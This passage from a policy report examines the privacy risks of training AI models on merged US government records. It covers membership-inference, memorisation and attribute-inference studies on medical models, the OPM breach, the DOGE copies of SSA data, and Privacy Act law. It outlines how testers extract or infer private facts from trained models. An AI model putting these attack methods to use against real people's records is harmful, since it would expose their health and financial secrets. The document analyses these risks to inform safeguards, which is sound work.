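Knolle and colleagues therefore scored each patient separately. They trained 200 models on each of seven clinical datasets, including X-rays, mammograms, heart traces and emergency-department records, using a random half of the patients for each model. Across each dataset the test did little better than chance, but every dataset contained a small group of patients whom it identified almost perfectly. Some emergency patients remained exposed even when the tester had only their age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle said in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously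 thought*.

A membership test can reveal much more about some people than others. Suppose one person in 100 on a list of names was in the training data. At the rates Nemecek and colleagues measured, a positive result raises the probability that a given person was in the data from 1% to about 1.5%. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% detected 4% of members on average but detected one particular record 99.9% of the time. For that record, a positive result would raise the probability from 1% to 91%. A tester can also tell which people are exposed, because their scores differ clearly between reference models trained with and without their records.

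People with unusual records were at greater risk. In the emergency data, patients on Medicaid were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset, and Black patients were 31% more common. Mammograms that suggested cancer were almost 13 times as common, although the models had learned to predict only breast density. This may be because models tend to memorize rare records. Government files contain many such records, including those of people with uncommon diseases or relatives in several countries.

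Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin images, the share of people with a score of 0.95 or more rose from none with the smallest model to one in 10,000, then one in 1,000, then one in ten with the most capable model, which was also trained on sharper images. Diagnosis also improved, so a developer who chose the best-performing model would have chosen the one that exposed the most people.

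Those scores may be somewhat too high. Jälkö and colleagues showed that training every reference model on overlapping samples from one fixed dataset makes the models more alike than they would be with fresh data, which inflates the measured separation. When each model trains on half the dataset, as in the *Nature* study, their simplest correction reduces a score of 0.95 to about 0.88. They found that this correction can overcorrect, and it leaves the highest scores very high, reducing 0.999 only to 0.986. They also agree that averages understate the risk to the most vulnerable people. The larger uncertainty for government is that Knolle and colleagues tested models that sort patients into categories and left models that generate text or life histories for later work.

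### Old records and new decisions

The slight extra confidence that reveals membership also has an effect even without an attacker. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (September 2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues split patients' records into earlier and later ones. They trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients, then compared the models' predictions about the later records, which no model had seen. If models trained on a patient's earlier records made different predictions about the later ones than models trained without them, the earlier records must have caused the difference.

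Such differences appeared in all four datasets. Most were small, but some exceeded 70 percentage points. In one collection of heart traces, differences appeared in records made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. The predictions shifted towards the person's earlier health. When patients came back with a condition they hadn't had before, the models trained on their old records missed it more often. Those models' accuracy was also overstated for patients whose health hadn't changed.

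Using a simpler model does not always protect privacy. In the emergency records, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave significantly different predictions for 2.25% of later records, compared with 0.12% for a neural network and 0.04% for logistic regression. The comparison did not include boosted trees, the method that won the Dutch contest.

All the data were medical, and Knolle and colleagues chose their later records to include many new conditions, so the study is better evidence of the error's direction than of its likely frequency. Applying it to benefits is an extrapolation, but to a similar situation. Suppose SSA trains a model on records up to 2022, when Joan was healthy and working, and uses it in 2024 to pick out disability claims for extra checks. If the bias carries over, the model would rate her claim as less likely to be genuine than the same claim from a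 woman whose records it had never trained on. It would serve people worst when their lives had really changed, and disability insurance exists to cover sudden changes in health. Similarly, if examiners had once found that someone was overpaid, the model might still rate that person as a risk long after they had gone back to a simple, correct claim.

An examiner may properly consider old records, which the examiner can read and Joan can dispute. But an influence stored in the model's weights would still have an effect even if the examiner had set the old file aside or SSA had corrected it.

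Knolle and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, not using a model on people in its training data, stops working as that data approaches the whole population. An agency would do better to train two models on separate halves of the population, keeping households together, and score each person with the model that had not trained on their records. Each model would train on half as many records, so the pair would cost about as much to train as one model of the same size trained on everyone. The split would also give a better test of accuracy, because most people's circumstances don't change much from year to year, which makes a model look more accurate when it is tested on people it trained on.

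### Guessing a missing fact

In the usual version of attribute inference, the attacker knows everything in Joan's record except one item, such as whether she has a given diagnosis. The attacker makes a copy of the record for each possible value, runs each copy through the model, and chooses the value that makes the model most confident about an outcome the attacker already knows. Better versions also account for how common each value is among similar people.

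Statisticians have filled gaps in surveys for decades by inferring missing answers from patterns in other people's records, a method called imputation. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested how much access to a trained model adds. On census and hospital data, they found that earlier attacks revealed almost nothing that imputation could not. Their own attack, which examined the model's weights, did better than imputation when the attacker had few other records to learn from. In one test on Texas hospital data, the aim was to identify the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 similar records, imputation was right for 62 and the attack for 64. With 50 records, imputation was right for 24 and the attack for 50.

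A model trained on merged tax, personnel and medical files would probably help an outsider guess facts about a person in them, because it would supply patterns the outsider lacked. Few people outside government have thousands of linked records from which to learn those patterns.

Tonekaboni and colleagues ran a similar test on the coded hospital records. They gave the model either a patient's age alone or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the history, and removed any codes that directly indicated the sensitive diagnosis. The model then generated many possible continuations, and the researchers counted a positive prediction if more than 30% of them contained the diagnosis. About 6% of the patients had a mental-health diagnosis.

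| What the attacker knew | Patients flagged for mental health | Share of flags that were correct | Share of cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0 | none flagged | 0% |
| 10 codes | 8 | 89% | 0.4% |
| 20 codes | 11 | 73% | 0.7% |
| 50 codes | 202 | 72% | 11% |

Age alone revealed no diagnosis. Knowing 50 codes was much more useful. Of the model's 202 flags, 146 were correct, though it still missed nearly nine in ten cases. The results were weaker for substance abuse (58% of flags correct, 8% of cases found) and infectious disease (41% and 2%). Anyone with 50 entries from a person's hospital record already has a lot of private information, but a pharmacist or an insurance clerk might have that much.

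### A leak or a sound inference

These figures do not show how the model reached its predictions. Tonekaboni and colleagues say a useful model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for one with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's tuberculosis was in the training data. One of the model's correct HIV predictions followed a very low count of a certain type of immune cell, which would also make a doctor suspicious. They were more worried about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. That concern is debatable, since repeated falls in middle age might make a doctor ask about drinking.

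One proposed test is to change a personal detail, such as the patient's age, and see whether the prediction disappears. If it does, the patient's record may have leaked, but this is weak proof because many diagnoses really do become more or less likely with age. A cleaner test is whether the model would make the same prediction if its developer had left the patient's records out of the training data. If it would, the prediction is an inference from other people's records, and if not, the patient's own record has leaked.

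Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, came close to running that test. They trained an open language model with 9 billion weights further on 378,035 notes from family doctors, with the patients' names left in. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, they compared 200 patients from the training data with 200 others of similar age, sex and length of history. The model wrote a note about each patient, and the researchers measured how well its mentions of the diagnosis distinguished the patients who had it, again on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

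When the prompt contained public facts such as age, job and number of children, the average score was 0.53, with no difference between patients in the training data and those outside it. When the prompt contained the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice location), the score for patients in the training data rose to 0.82 for HIV and 0.91 for abortion. The gaps of 0.32 and 0.29 between the groups imply scores of about 0.50 and 0.62 for patients outside the training data. Almost all of the HIV result therefore leaked from the training data, while a small part of the abortion result was ordinary inference, presumably from age and sex.

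Ronaghi and colleagues designed the experiment to find the worst case. Every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the model trained on the notes three times with names left in. A developer who trained on tokens without names could expect lower figures. However, SSA's case files are more like the notes, and a benefits letter contains much the same information as an appointment reminder.

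### Whether a good guess is a privacy harm

Many researchers would say that a sound inference is not a breach of privacy. A model that has learned that long medical leave often goes with depression has learned something about illness and work, as a medical study might. It would make the same guess about a person on long leave even if she had never given the government a form, so she has no special complaint about the use of her file. If such guesses counted as breaches, so would most medical statistics.

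Jayaraman and Evans accept this only where the attacker already knows the population's patterns. If the model supplies those patterns, it makes the attacker better at guessing a private fact about a particular person. Jayaraman and Evans cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode's view that this is a privacy risk whether or not the person was in the training data. That seems right in Joan's case, because a correct guess by her neighbour would harm her as much as if he had read her file. The 56 patients whom the hospital model wrongly flagged for mental illness would also suffer if an employer believed the prediction, even though no secret had leaked.

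Leaving Joan's records out of training prevents the model from leaking them, but it doesn't stop people from using the model to infer facts about her. Preventing harm from those inferences requires limits on who may query the model about her and what they may do with the answers.

Inference is a risk with ordinary statistical models too, but it bears on whether to train a foundation model because such a model allows many more inferences. An equation fitted to predict overpayments can predict only overpayments, whereas a model trained to predict every next event in a person's life will give anyone allowed to query it a probability for any of those events, including a diagnosis, a divorce or a pregnancy.

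## What a breach would cost: the OPM hack and after

In 2014 and 2015, hackers copied files on about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the agency that manages the US federal workforce. No comparable theft of a merged federal database is publicly known, so this one is the closest guide to the harm such a theft would do. Enough time has also passed to see how much compensation the victims received and how many of the stolen facts are still true.

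### How the hackers got in

Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee investigated for a year and published a 241-page report in September 2016. The committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) puts the earliest known intrusion in July 2012, a date the investigators inferred from malware found three years later. In March 2014, OPM learned that an intruder was stealing technical documents about the systems that held background investigations, the checks the government makes on people who need security clearances. OPM chose to watch the intruder for a while to learn more.

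On 7 May 2014, while OPM was watching the first intruder, a second logged in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks. OPM expelled the first intruder on 27 May, in an operation it called the "Big Bang", and thought its network was clean, but the second remained. In July and August the hackers copied the background investigation files. In December they moved from OPM's network into an Interior Department data centre that stored OPM's personnel records, and copied those too. They stole fingerprint data on 26 March 2015. OPM noticed suspicious traffic only on 15 April, when a contractor pointed out connections to a web address registered to "Steve Rogers", Captain America's real name.

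Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) quotes the House finding that 99% of people needed only a password to enter OPM's networks. The investigators thought requiring a second proof of identity could have significantly delayed or limited the theft. The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, refused to support the report because he thought it said too little about contractors, one of whom had lost the credentials. A Homeland Security official testified at the time that encryption would not have stopped an intruder with a valid log-in.

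OPM was also poorly equipped to protect such valuable files. An appendix to the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) puts the agency's cybersecurity spending at $7 million in each fiscal year from 2013 to 2015. In 2015 the Treasury spent $271 million and the Defense Department $9.1 billion.

### What they took, and what they missed

The first public figure for stolen fingerprints was 1.1 million sets. OPM (2015) raised it to 5.6 million that September, after finding archived records that nobody had analysed. The counts of 4.2 million personnel files and 21.5 million background investigation records have not changed. They add up to 25.7 million, but the usual total is 22.1 million, which implies that about 3.6 million people were in both groups.

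The background files were the most damaging because they included Standard Form 86, the clearance application. Applicants must disclose treatment for mental illness, drug use, heavy drinking and money troubles, including gambling debts. They must also list relatives and foreign contacts, and the hackers obtained the Social Security numbers of many applicants' spouses and partners.

Joan had been a federal employee since 2011, so her personnel file would probably have been among the 4.2 million. The thieves would have learned her name, birth date, address and Social Security number, but not the contents of her tax returns, which were at the IRS. Keeping records separate seems to have limited the loss even inside OPM. OPM's *Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025), a court exhibit describing the breach, reports no evidence that the theft affected payroll, retirement or health records. That lack of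 evidence is less reassuring than it sounds, because OPM did not log traffic in and out of its main background investigation system until March 2014. The House investigators concluded that nobody would ever know for certain everything the hackers took.

### What a foreign government could do with the files

Security companies have tied the hacker groups named in the House report to China, and most American officials and analysts blame the Chinese government, which denies responsibility. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, would say only that the attack came from overseas. The investigators wrote that the value of the files to a foreign intelligence service "cannot be overstated, nor will it ever be fully known".

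The best-documented consequence was that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) withdrew a number of officers from Beijing, according to a Washington Post report that Krebs on Security (2016) recounts. Some CIA officers worked at the embassy there under cover as State Department diplomats. The CIA ran its own background checks, so OPM had no records on them. Anyone with the stolen data could compare it with a list of embassy staff, and a diplomat with no file would look like a spy. The withdrawal was a precaution and doesn't establish that China had identified anyone. It does show that keeping records separate gives limited protection. The CIA's files stayed safe, but their absence from OPM's records could still expose its officers.

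Krebs also wrote that someone in the intelligence community had asked whether the hackers, if they could read OPM's files unnoticed for so long, could also have changed them, for example to grant a clearance to an agent of their own. Krebs had heard no good answer.

### What the victims received

OPM offered the victims credit monitoring and identity theft insurance, and Congress extended the coverage to ten years. The two main contracts were worth $340 million and up to $416 million, according to Government Executive's *Feds claims just 7% of available funds from OPM breach settlement* (2025). Together they would have paid for about a century of OPM's cybersecurity at its old budget. GAO thought that much insurance was probably unnecessary. Credit monitoring can catch a loan taken out in a victim's name, but it doesn't protect an applicant from a foreign agent who knows about their debts.

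Employees and their unions sued OPM and KeyPoint. A district judge dismissed the cases in 2017, partly because the thieves appeared to be spies, who would have little interest in opening credit cards. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed most of that decision in 2019 (*In re: U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation*, D.C. Circuit). The majority pointed out that a thief can want both secrets and money, and that some plaintiffs had reported fraudulent tax returns and new accounts in their names. It therefore found the risk of future identity theft substantial enough for them to sue. It also let them seek damages under the Privacy Act, because they alleged that OPM had knowingly refused to protect their records after years of warnings from its inspector general. One judge dissented in part, seeing espionage as the obvious explanation. The ruling assumed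 that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and no court later decided whether the theft had caused the fraud.

The parties settled in 2022 for $63 million, with the government to pay $60 million and the contractor the rest (Orrick, 2022). Each valid claim would bring between $700 and $10,000. More than 27,000 people applied, and just over 5,000 received a total of $4.8 million, less than the $7 million their lawyers earned. The remaining $58.2 million was due to go back to the Treasury. Dan Girard, one of the lawyers, explained that the one surviving claim allowed payment only for proven financial loss. The payments come to about 22 cents for each person whose data the hackers took, which is a poor measure of the harm the theft did.

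### Why these records keep their value

A stolen password or card number becomes useless once it is replaced. The appeals judges observed that Social Security numbers and addresses are harder to replace, and that "birth dates and fingerprints are with us forever". People also cannot change the fact that they once used drugs, had a spell of depression or had a brother living abroad.

Some stolen data could even become more useful over time. OPM acknowledged in 2015 that criminals could do little with fingerprints at the time, but that new technology might change this. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director quoted in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Cyber Aware Case Study*, said the files would remain valuable to China until the people in them "age off". Someone who applied for a clearance at 25 in 2014 is now 37 and could work for another thirty years, much longer than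 the ten years of protection that Congress ordered in December 2015.

If a clearance file lost 3% of its usefulness each year, as people retired or died and their circumstances changed, it would still have 74% after ten years (0.97¹⁰) and 40% after thirty. Schneier advised Congress to stop the flow of data from agencies so that whatever adversaries had already taken would soon be outdated. That would work well for bank balances but badly for medical histories. A fair estimate of the harm from a theft has to count every year the data stays useful.

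### A simple model of expected loss

The average yearly cost of theft from a store of records is

expected loss = chance of theft in a year × value taken.

If ten agencies each held a store of records whose theft would do $100 million of harm over the years, and each had a 5% chance of having it stolen in any one year, their combined expected loss would be 10 × 0.05 × $100 million, or $50 million a year.

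Merging the ten stores raises the value taken, and by more than simple addition, because linked files such as Joan's reveal things that no single agency's file does. Say that this makes the merged store worth $1.5 billion instead of $1 billion. The chance of theft may rise because a richer prize attracts more skilled and patient attackers, and because more people need access. It may also fall, since the government can spend ten security budgets on one system. With these invented numbers, the outcome depends almost entirely on the chance of theft:

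| Arrangement | Chance of theft in a year | Value taken | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate stores | 5% each | $100 million each | $50 million |
| One merged store, no better defended | 5% | $1.5 billion | $75 million |
| One merged store, well defended | 1% | $1.5 billion | $15 million |
| One merged store that a thief can enter through any of the ten agencies | 40% | $1.5 billion | $602 million |
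| One well-defended merged store, with the ten originals still running | 1%, plus 5% for each original | as above | $65 million |

If each of ten agencies has an independent 5% chance of a break-in, the chance that at least one suffers a break-in is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If merging the records makes them worth 1.5 times as much, the expected loss stays the same when the chance of theft from the merged store is 3.3%. Below that, merging reduces the expected loss.

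OPM's history supports the case for a well-protected store. A small agency with $7 million for security was guarding some of the most sensitive files in the government. After the breach, the government created a new bureau for background investigations and made the Defense Department responsible for the bureau's computer systems. The hackers' route, however, supports Schneier's case for separation, because they reached the personnel records through a connection between OPM's network and Interior's data centre.

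A breach in Bulgaria shows the risk of connecting many services to one store of records. In July 2019 a hacker sent journalists files copied from the National Revenue Agency, the country's tax authority. The files covered more than six million people, living and dead, in a country of about seven million. Officials said the hacker got in through a little-used service for value-added tax refunds and took only about 3% of the agency's data. The European Court of Justice later ruled that a person's fear of misuse can itself be damage that deserves compensation, so Bulgarians do not have to prove financial loss, a requirement that excluded most OPM victims.

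The last row of the table is the most realistic for the United States. SSA still needs its own system to pay Joan, and the IRS still needs one to tax her. A merged store built alongside them adds $15 million to the expected loss however well the government defends it. The saving would come from shutting down weak old systems, and no account of the present merger describes that as its main result.

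An average also hides the difference between ten small thefts and one huge one. OPM's monitoring contracts cost about $34 per person. At that price, monitoring the whole US population after a theft of the merged store would cost about $11 billion.

### People who already have access

Insiders can steal records without breaking in. Between 2018 and 2020 Charles Littlejohn, a contractor working for the IRS, copied the tax returns of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans and gave them to the New York Times and the investigative newsroom ProPublica. He ran broad searches to hide whom he was looking for, and he uploaded the results to a private website to avoid controls on large downloads. In January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum for the offence. The IRS later counted more than 400,000 affected taxpayers, most of them businesses. Littlejohn could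 reach only tax data, but with the same access to a merged store he could also have taken the subjects' medical and benefits records.

The chance of such a leak grows with the number of people who have access, just as the chance of extracting a record from a model grows with the number of tries. Suppose each person has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking the data in a year. If ten separate stores have 2,000 users each, every store has a 2% chance of a leak, and the combined expected loss is about $20 million. If all 20,000 people can read one merged store, the chance of a leak is 18% and the expected loss is $272 million. The expected loss rises because each person can take fifteen times as much, even though no one is more likely to leak. If only 500 people can read the merged store, the chance falls to 0.5% and the expected loss to $7.5 million, less than for the separate stores. But Executive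 Order 14243 tells agencies to give access to a wide class of officials.

### The copied Social Security database

In August 2025 Charles Borges, then SSA's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint about a copy of the Numident. This is the agency's master file of every Social Security number ever issued, with each holder's name and birth date. Borges alleged that DOGE officials had put a live copy in a private section of the agency's cloud. According to WYSU (2025), other former DOGE staff could access the copy, and its security was inadequate. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database* (2026) reports that the copy lacked the independent monitoring that agency policy normally requires, and that an internal risk assessment had warned of "catastrophic impact" if anyone compromised the data.

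SSA replied that the data was in a secure environment, separated from the internet. In a letter to the Senate that September, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *SSA tells Senate data remains secure after whistleblower allegations tied to DOGE*, Commissioner Frank Bisignano wrote that the agency had found no evidence of unauthorised access, leaking or hacking, and pointed to yearly audits of the cloud system. Both sides could be right, because Borges was complaining mainly about how the officials had made and guarded the copy, and a badly guarded copy may never be breached. But if independent monitoring really was missing, the lack of evidence is less reassuring.

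The government's admissions in January 2026 concerned other transfers. Besides the unapproved Cloudflare server, the Justice Department disclosed that on 3 March 2025 a DOGE team member had sent Homeland Security an encrypted file, which SSA believes held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. Michigan Public reported that SSA had been unable to open the file to check. The department also disclosed that a team member had signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political advocacy group. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over DOGE's access promptly sent these corrections to the appeals court.

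In March a second whistleblower made the more serious claim that a former DOGE engineer had told colleagues he had the Numident and SSA's death file, which together cover more than 500 million living and dead people, and that he had at least one of them on a thumb drive. He allegedly wanted help moving the data to a personal computer so he could "sanitize" it for his new employer, and said he expected a presidential pardon if he had broken the law. SSA's inspector general and members of Congress began investigating. No public finding has confirmed the claim or ruled it out. In July Democratic senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Ron Wyden pressed Bisignano again after what FedScoop's *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’* (2026) describes as inadequate replies. When American Oversight sued in November, SSA had released none of the emails and texts the group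 had requested.

The allegation is at least physically plausible. At 200 bytes each, half a billion records take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary thumb drive. One person could carry off a basic identity file on nearly everyone in the country without a model or any further consolidation.

### The database, the training copy and the weights

Training a model on merged records creates two more things to steal, the training copy (the token sequences that the developer prepares from the database) and the model weights. The table assumes 330 million people, each with 20 kilobytes of records and 1,000 two-byte tokens in the training copy, and a model with 70 billion two-byte weights. It also assumes that the thief has a connection of 100 megabits a second, about the speed of home broadband.

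| Target | Size | Time to copy out | What it holds about Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged database | 6.6 terabytes | 6 days | Name, Social Security number, exact sums, doctors' reports |
| Training copy | 660 gigabytes | 15 hours | A dated history without her name |
| Weights | 140 gigabytes | 3 hours | Fragments of the history at most, and predictions about the rest |

All three fit on portable drives, so size alone doesn't set the weights apart. A small file is easier to steal unnoticed from a monitored network, but the OPM hackers had months and would not have needed that advantage.

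The database is the most valuable to a thief, who can use it immediately. The training copy is nearly as valuable to anyone who knows a few dates in a person's life and can use them to find that person's sequence. The model's weights are worth much less, because the model can store on average at most one line of text per person, and the thief has to extract it by guessing and then work out which answers are true.

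Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a well-defended merged database has an expected loss of $15 million a year. If the training copy is worth $1 billion and has the same 1% chance of theft, it adds $10 million. If the weights are worth $100 million and have a 3% chance of theft because more computers hold them, they add $3 million. Together they nearly double the expected loss, to $28 million, and most of the increase comes from the training copy. A developer can remove that part by deleting the copy when training ends, but will then have to rebuild it whenever the model is retrained.

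The weights add serious risk when copies are sent to places that don't hold the database. A hacker who has already entered the database gains little by taking the model too. But the agency might send the model to fifty field offices, a contractor or an allied government that would never have received the database. If that raised the chance of the weights being stolen to 15%, they would add as much to the expected loss as the database itself. People are also most likely to be careless with these copies, since a file of numbers doesn't look like anyone's record.

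The invented $100 million may be too low for one kind of thief. Extraction and attribute inference both work best for someone who already knows a lot about the target, and whoever took OPM's files knows a lot about 22 million people. An intelligence service could prompt a stolen model with an official's jobs, addresses and family history from 2014 and get estimates of the official's later debts, illnesses and divorces. Some estimates would be wrong, but a service choosing whom to approach can tolerate many errors. The model would make the old stolen data more useful, and the owners of that data would have no way of knowing.

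A theft of weights would also be harder to clean up after. OPM could eventually write to the people whose files the hackers had copied, because it knew whose records they were. An agency that lost a model's weights would have to test, person by person, whose details someone could extract, or else warn everyone in the training data. It could not recall the stolen weights, and later corrections to its own database would not reach them. Both are also true of a stolen database, so Schneier's description of training as a permanent record is fair but not specific to models.

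A model could reduce the risk if it replaced access to the records for most people. In the earlier example, 20,000 people can read the merged store, and the expected loss from leaks is $272 million. If 500 of them kept that access and the rest got only the model, the expected loss would fall to about $26 million, even if all 20,000 could copy the weights. The model would suit planners and researchers, who want to know what usually happens to people like Joan. A caseworker deciding her claim needs her actual file, and so would still need access to the records.

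## Whether agencies may lawfully use records for training

The Privacy Act of 1974 does not mention training models. Whether a training project is lawful depends on who trains the model, whose records they use, and what the agency does with the result. An agency faces the fewest obstacles when it trains on its own files. To train on another agency's files, it needs an applicable exception, and for tax returns only Congress can create one. When a contractor trains the model, much depends on the contract.

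### What the Privacy Act requires

The Privacy Act applies to systems of records, the groups of files that an agency searches by name or by an identifier such as a Social Security number. Tax returns, personnel files and disability claims are all in such systems. The Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so a foreign student whose wages appear in the same tax files has few rights under it.

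The Privacy Act's central rule is that an agency may not disclose a record "to any person, or to another agency" without the written consent of the person the record is about, apart from about a dozen exceptions. Other duties apply even if the record never leaves the agency.

| Duty | What it could mean for training |
|---|---|
| Keep only personal information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or executive order | Developers want every field in case the model finds a use for it, but the agency should be able to justify each one |
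| Tell people, on the form they fill in, what the information is for and who may receive it | Forms from past decades could not have mentioned training |
| Publish new uses of a system at least 30 days ahead and invite comments | The public might hear of a training project before it starts |
| Keep records used in decisions accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair | Errors in old records could affect decisions through the model |
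| Protect records against foreseeable threats | The training copy needs as much protection as the database |
| Log disclosures and tell recipients about later corrections | An outside developer could learn that Joan's file was wrong after training on it |

The heads of the CIA and of criminal law enforcement agencies may exempt their record systems from many of the Privacy Act's duties, though not from its ban on disclosure.

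### An agency that trains on its own files

Suppose SSA's engineers train a model on disability claims, using SSA's own computers. One exception lets an agency share records with its officers and employees "who have a need for the record in the performance of their duties". SSA decides what those duties are, so once it assigns engineers to build the model, it can easily argue that they need the claims. If the exception applies, SSA wouldn't need Joan's consent or have to log the engineers' access.

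Opponents of the project would probably do better to argue about notice. The Act requires 30 days' notice of "any new use or intended use of the information in the system", which sounds broad enough to include training. SSA could reply that Congress attached this requirement to the published list of routine uses, which are disclosures outside the agency. Both readings are plausible, so a cautious agency would publish a notice, since a month's delay is minor compared with the risk of a court undoing the project.

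The accuracy duty matters when the Social Security Administration (SSA) uses the model to make decisions about people. In October 2026, SSA announced in *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) that it had corrected nearly 15% of all active Social Security numbers since the start of the Trump administration. It had added 17 million missing dates of death and updated about 25 million records that lacked citizenship information, and was still correcting 8.5 million records with the wrong citizenship status. A model trained before the corrections would still reflect the old data, and SSA would have trouble arguing that a decision based on the model's output was based on accurate records.

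### Who counts as an employee

The exception for staff covers only people who work for the agency that holds the records, and much of the DOGE litigation has been about who those people are. In spring 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland restricted the DOGE team's access to personal records at SSA. The unions and retirees who sued called her order modest because it kept out only team members without training and background checks, according to The Jackpot's *Supreme Court Sides With Trump in Two DOGE Suits*. That June the Supreme Court suspended the order in three unsigned paragraphs, which let DOGE staff use the records while the case went on, but the justices did not decide whether the access was lawful.

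In April 2026 the trial court ordered discovery in the case, so the government has to hand over documents and answer questions. That evidence could show whether DOGE staff trained a model on the records, which no filing or audit has established.

Other judges have disagreed about what access DOGE staff needed. In June 2025 a federal judge in New York found that OPM had probably broken the law by opening its personnel records to them. In August a divided appeals court in Richmond lifted an injunction that had protected records at the Treasury, the Education Department and OPM. The majority thought people hired to modernise an agency's computer systems might well need access to all of them. An agency could defend a training project in the same way, since a model of a whole caseload can't be built from a few files.

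In February 2025 Judge John Bates declined to block DOGE's access to records at the Departments of Labor and of Health and Human Services. He thought DOGE could probably lend its staff to the departments, which would make them department employees for this purpose, though this was a provisional view from the first weeks of the case. He also noted that the government treated DOGE as an agency when that let it lend staff, but not when that would have imposed legal duties. The question of borrowed staff will come up again with training because few benefits agencies employ people who can build a large model. If staff on loan count as employees, an agency can bring in a team from elsewhere in government without disclosing records outside the agency.

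### Training on another agency's files

Building a merged sequence of Joan's life requires records from several agencies, so at least one of them has to disclose its records to another. Agencies most often rely on the routine use exception. The agency must already have published a notice that covers the disclosure, and the new purpose must be "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". Courts usually look for what one of them called a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the two purposes.

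Judge Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied this test in June 2026 in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. SSA had opened its citizenship records to Homeland Security so that states could check their voters. She held that SSA had collected the information to decide who could work and who qualified for benefits, purposes unrelated to checking voters. SSA had warned that the citizenship data was accurate for its own programmes but might be out of date for anything else.

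The government argued that SSA had issued the numbers and so had never "collected" them. Sooknanan answered that SSA collects a record when it attaches a number to the details an applicant supplies. The government also pointed out that agencies have used Social Security numbers to identify people for decades, but this didn't explain why SSA had gathered the information in the first place. Finally, the government relied on 1987 White House guidance that treated any use the executive branch thought "necessary and proper" as routine. Sooknanan declined to defer to the guidance, partly because the Supreme Court has told judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

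Narrow models are more likely than general ones to meet this standard. If Medicare gave hospital records to SSA to train a model that checks the medical evidence in disability claims, the two purposes would be close, since Medicare covers many people because they are disabled. An agency supplying records for a foundation model can't name every task the model will do. It could describe the purpose as improving federal programmes, but almost any use would fit that description, so the test would exclude very little.

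The ruling also rested on a stricter law, the Social Security Act, which makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential if officials obtained them under any law enacted since October 1990. Sooknanan treated the government as having conceded that the sharing broke this rule, because the government argued only that nobody could sue over the sharing and that other statutes allowed it. An agency can't avoid the rule by publishing a routine use, so a project that used those numbers to join Joan's files would need its own authority from Congress.

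Her decision is not final. The D.C. Circuit expedited the appeal in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), and the Supreme Court has let the government keep using the system in the meantime. According to the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the government's broadest argument is that an immigration statute lets Homeland Security use these records regardless of other laws. If the government wins on that ground, the compatibility test would still apply to every other purpose, including training a model for health or benefits.

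#### The exception for research

An agency may also hand over records for statistical research if the recipient promises in writing to use them only for research or statistics and the agency transfers them in a form that doesn't identify anyone.

Each condition is a problem for training. Joan's sequence omits her name, but someone who knew a few of her dates could still identify her. Coarser data, such as years instead of days and broad job groups, would reduce this risk but make the model somewhat less accurate. The promise limits how the model can be used after training. A recipient could train a model to forecast how many people will claim disability benefits in 2030, but using it to score Joan's claim would break the promise, even if the recipient hadn't intended that use when training began.

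#### The rules on matching

The 1988 rules on computer matching apply mainly when agencies compare records to check who qualifies for a federal benefit or to recover money already paid. The agencies must sign a written agreement that describes every item of data, estimates the savings and gives start and end dates. A board inside each agency reviews the agreement, normally with a cost-benefit analysis, and Congress receives a copy 30 days before it takes effect. An agreement lasts at most 18 months, and the boards can renew it for one more year.

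If an agency used a model trained on merged records to look for overpayments, these rules would protect Joan, provided the work counted as matching. SSA normally could not cut her payments because of the result alone. Someone would first have to independently verify the facts, such as how much she earned and in which months, then tell her what they found and give her a chance to contest it. She would have 30 days to reply unless another rule set the period. A caseworker would still have to look for the wages, because a high score from a model is not a fact that anyone can verify this way.

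The matching rules have two large gaps. They exempt matching for research as long as nobody uses the data to make decisions about particular people. An agency could therefore join the files and train the model as research, and the rules might begin to apply only when it used the model on claimants, after the model had been trained. Congress also exempted matches that the Department of Health and Human Services carries out to find fraud, waste and abuse. That department runs Medicare, where Ellison and others expect AI to save money by catching fraud.

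EPIC (2025) objected that SSA had identified no matching agreement for the expanded SAVE system. The objection is stronger for benefit checks than for voter checks, because Congress's definition of matching mainly covers benefits and federal payrolls.

Opponents of merging also cite Congress's statement in 1988 that it was not authorising a national data bank. The statement removes one possible justification for building one, but doesn't itself prohibit a data bank that another law allows. The prohibition comes from the ban on disclosure, and an agency with a valid exception for every transfer could in principle assemble a similar data bank piece by piece.

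### Social Security's Client Data System

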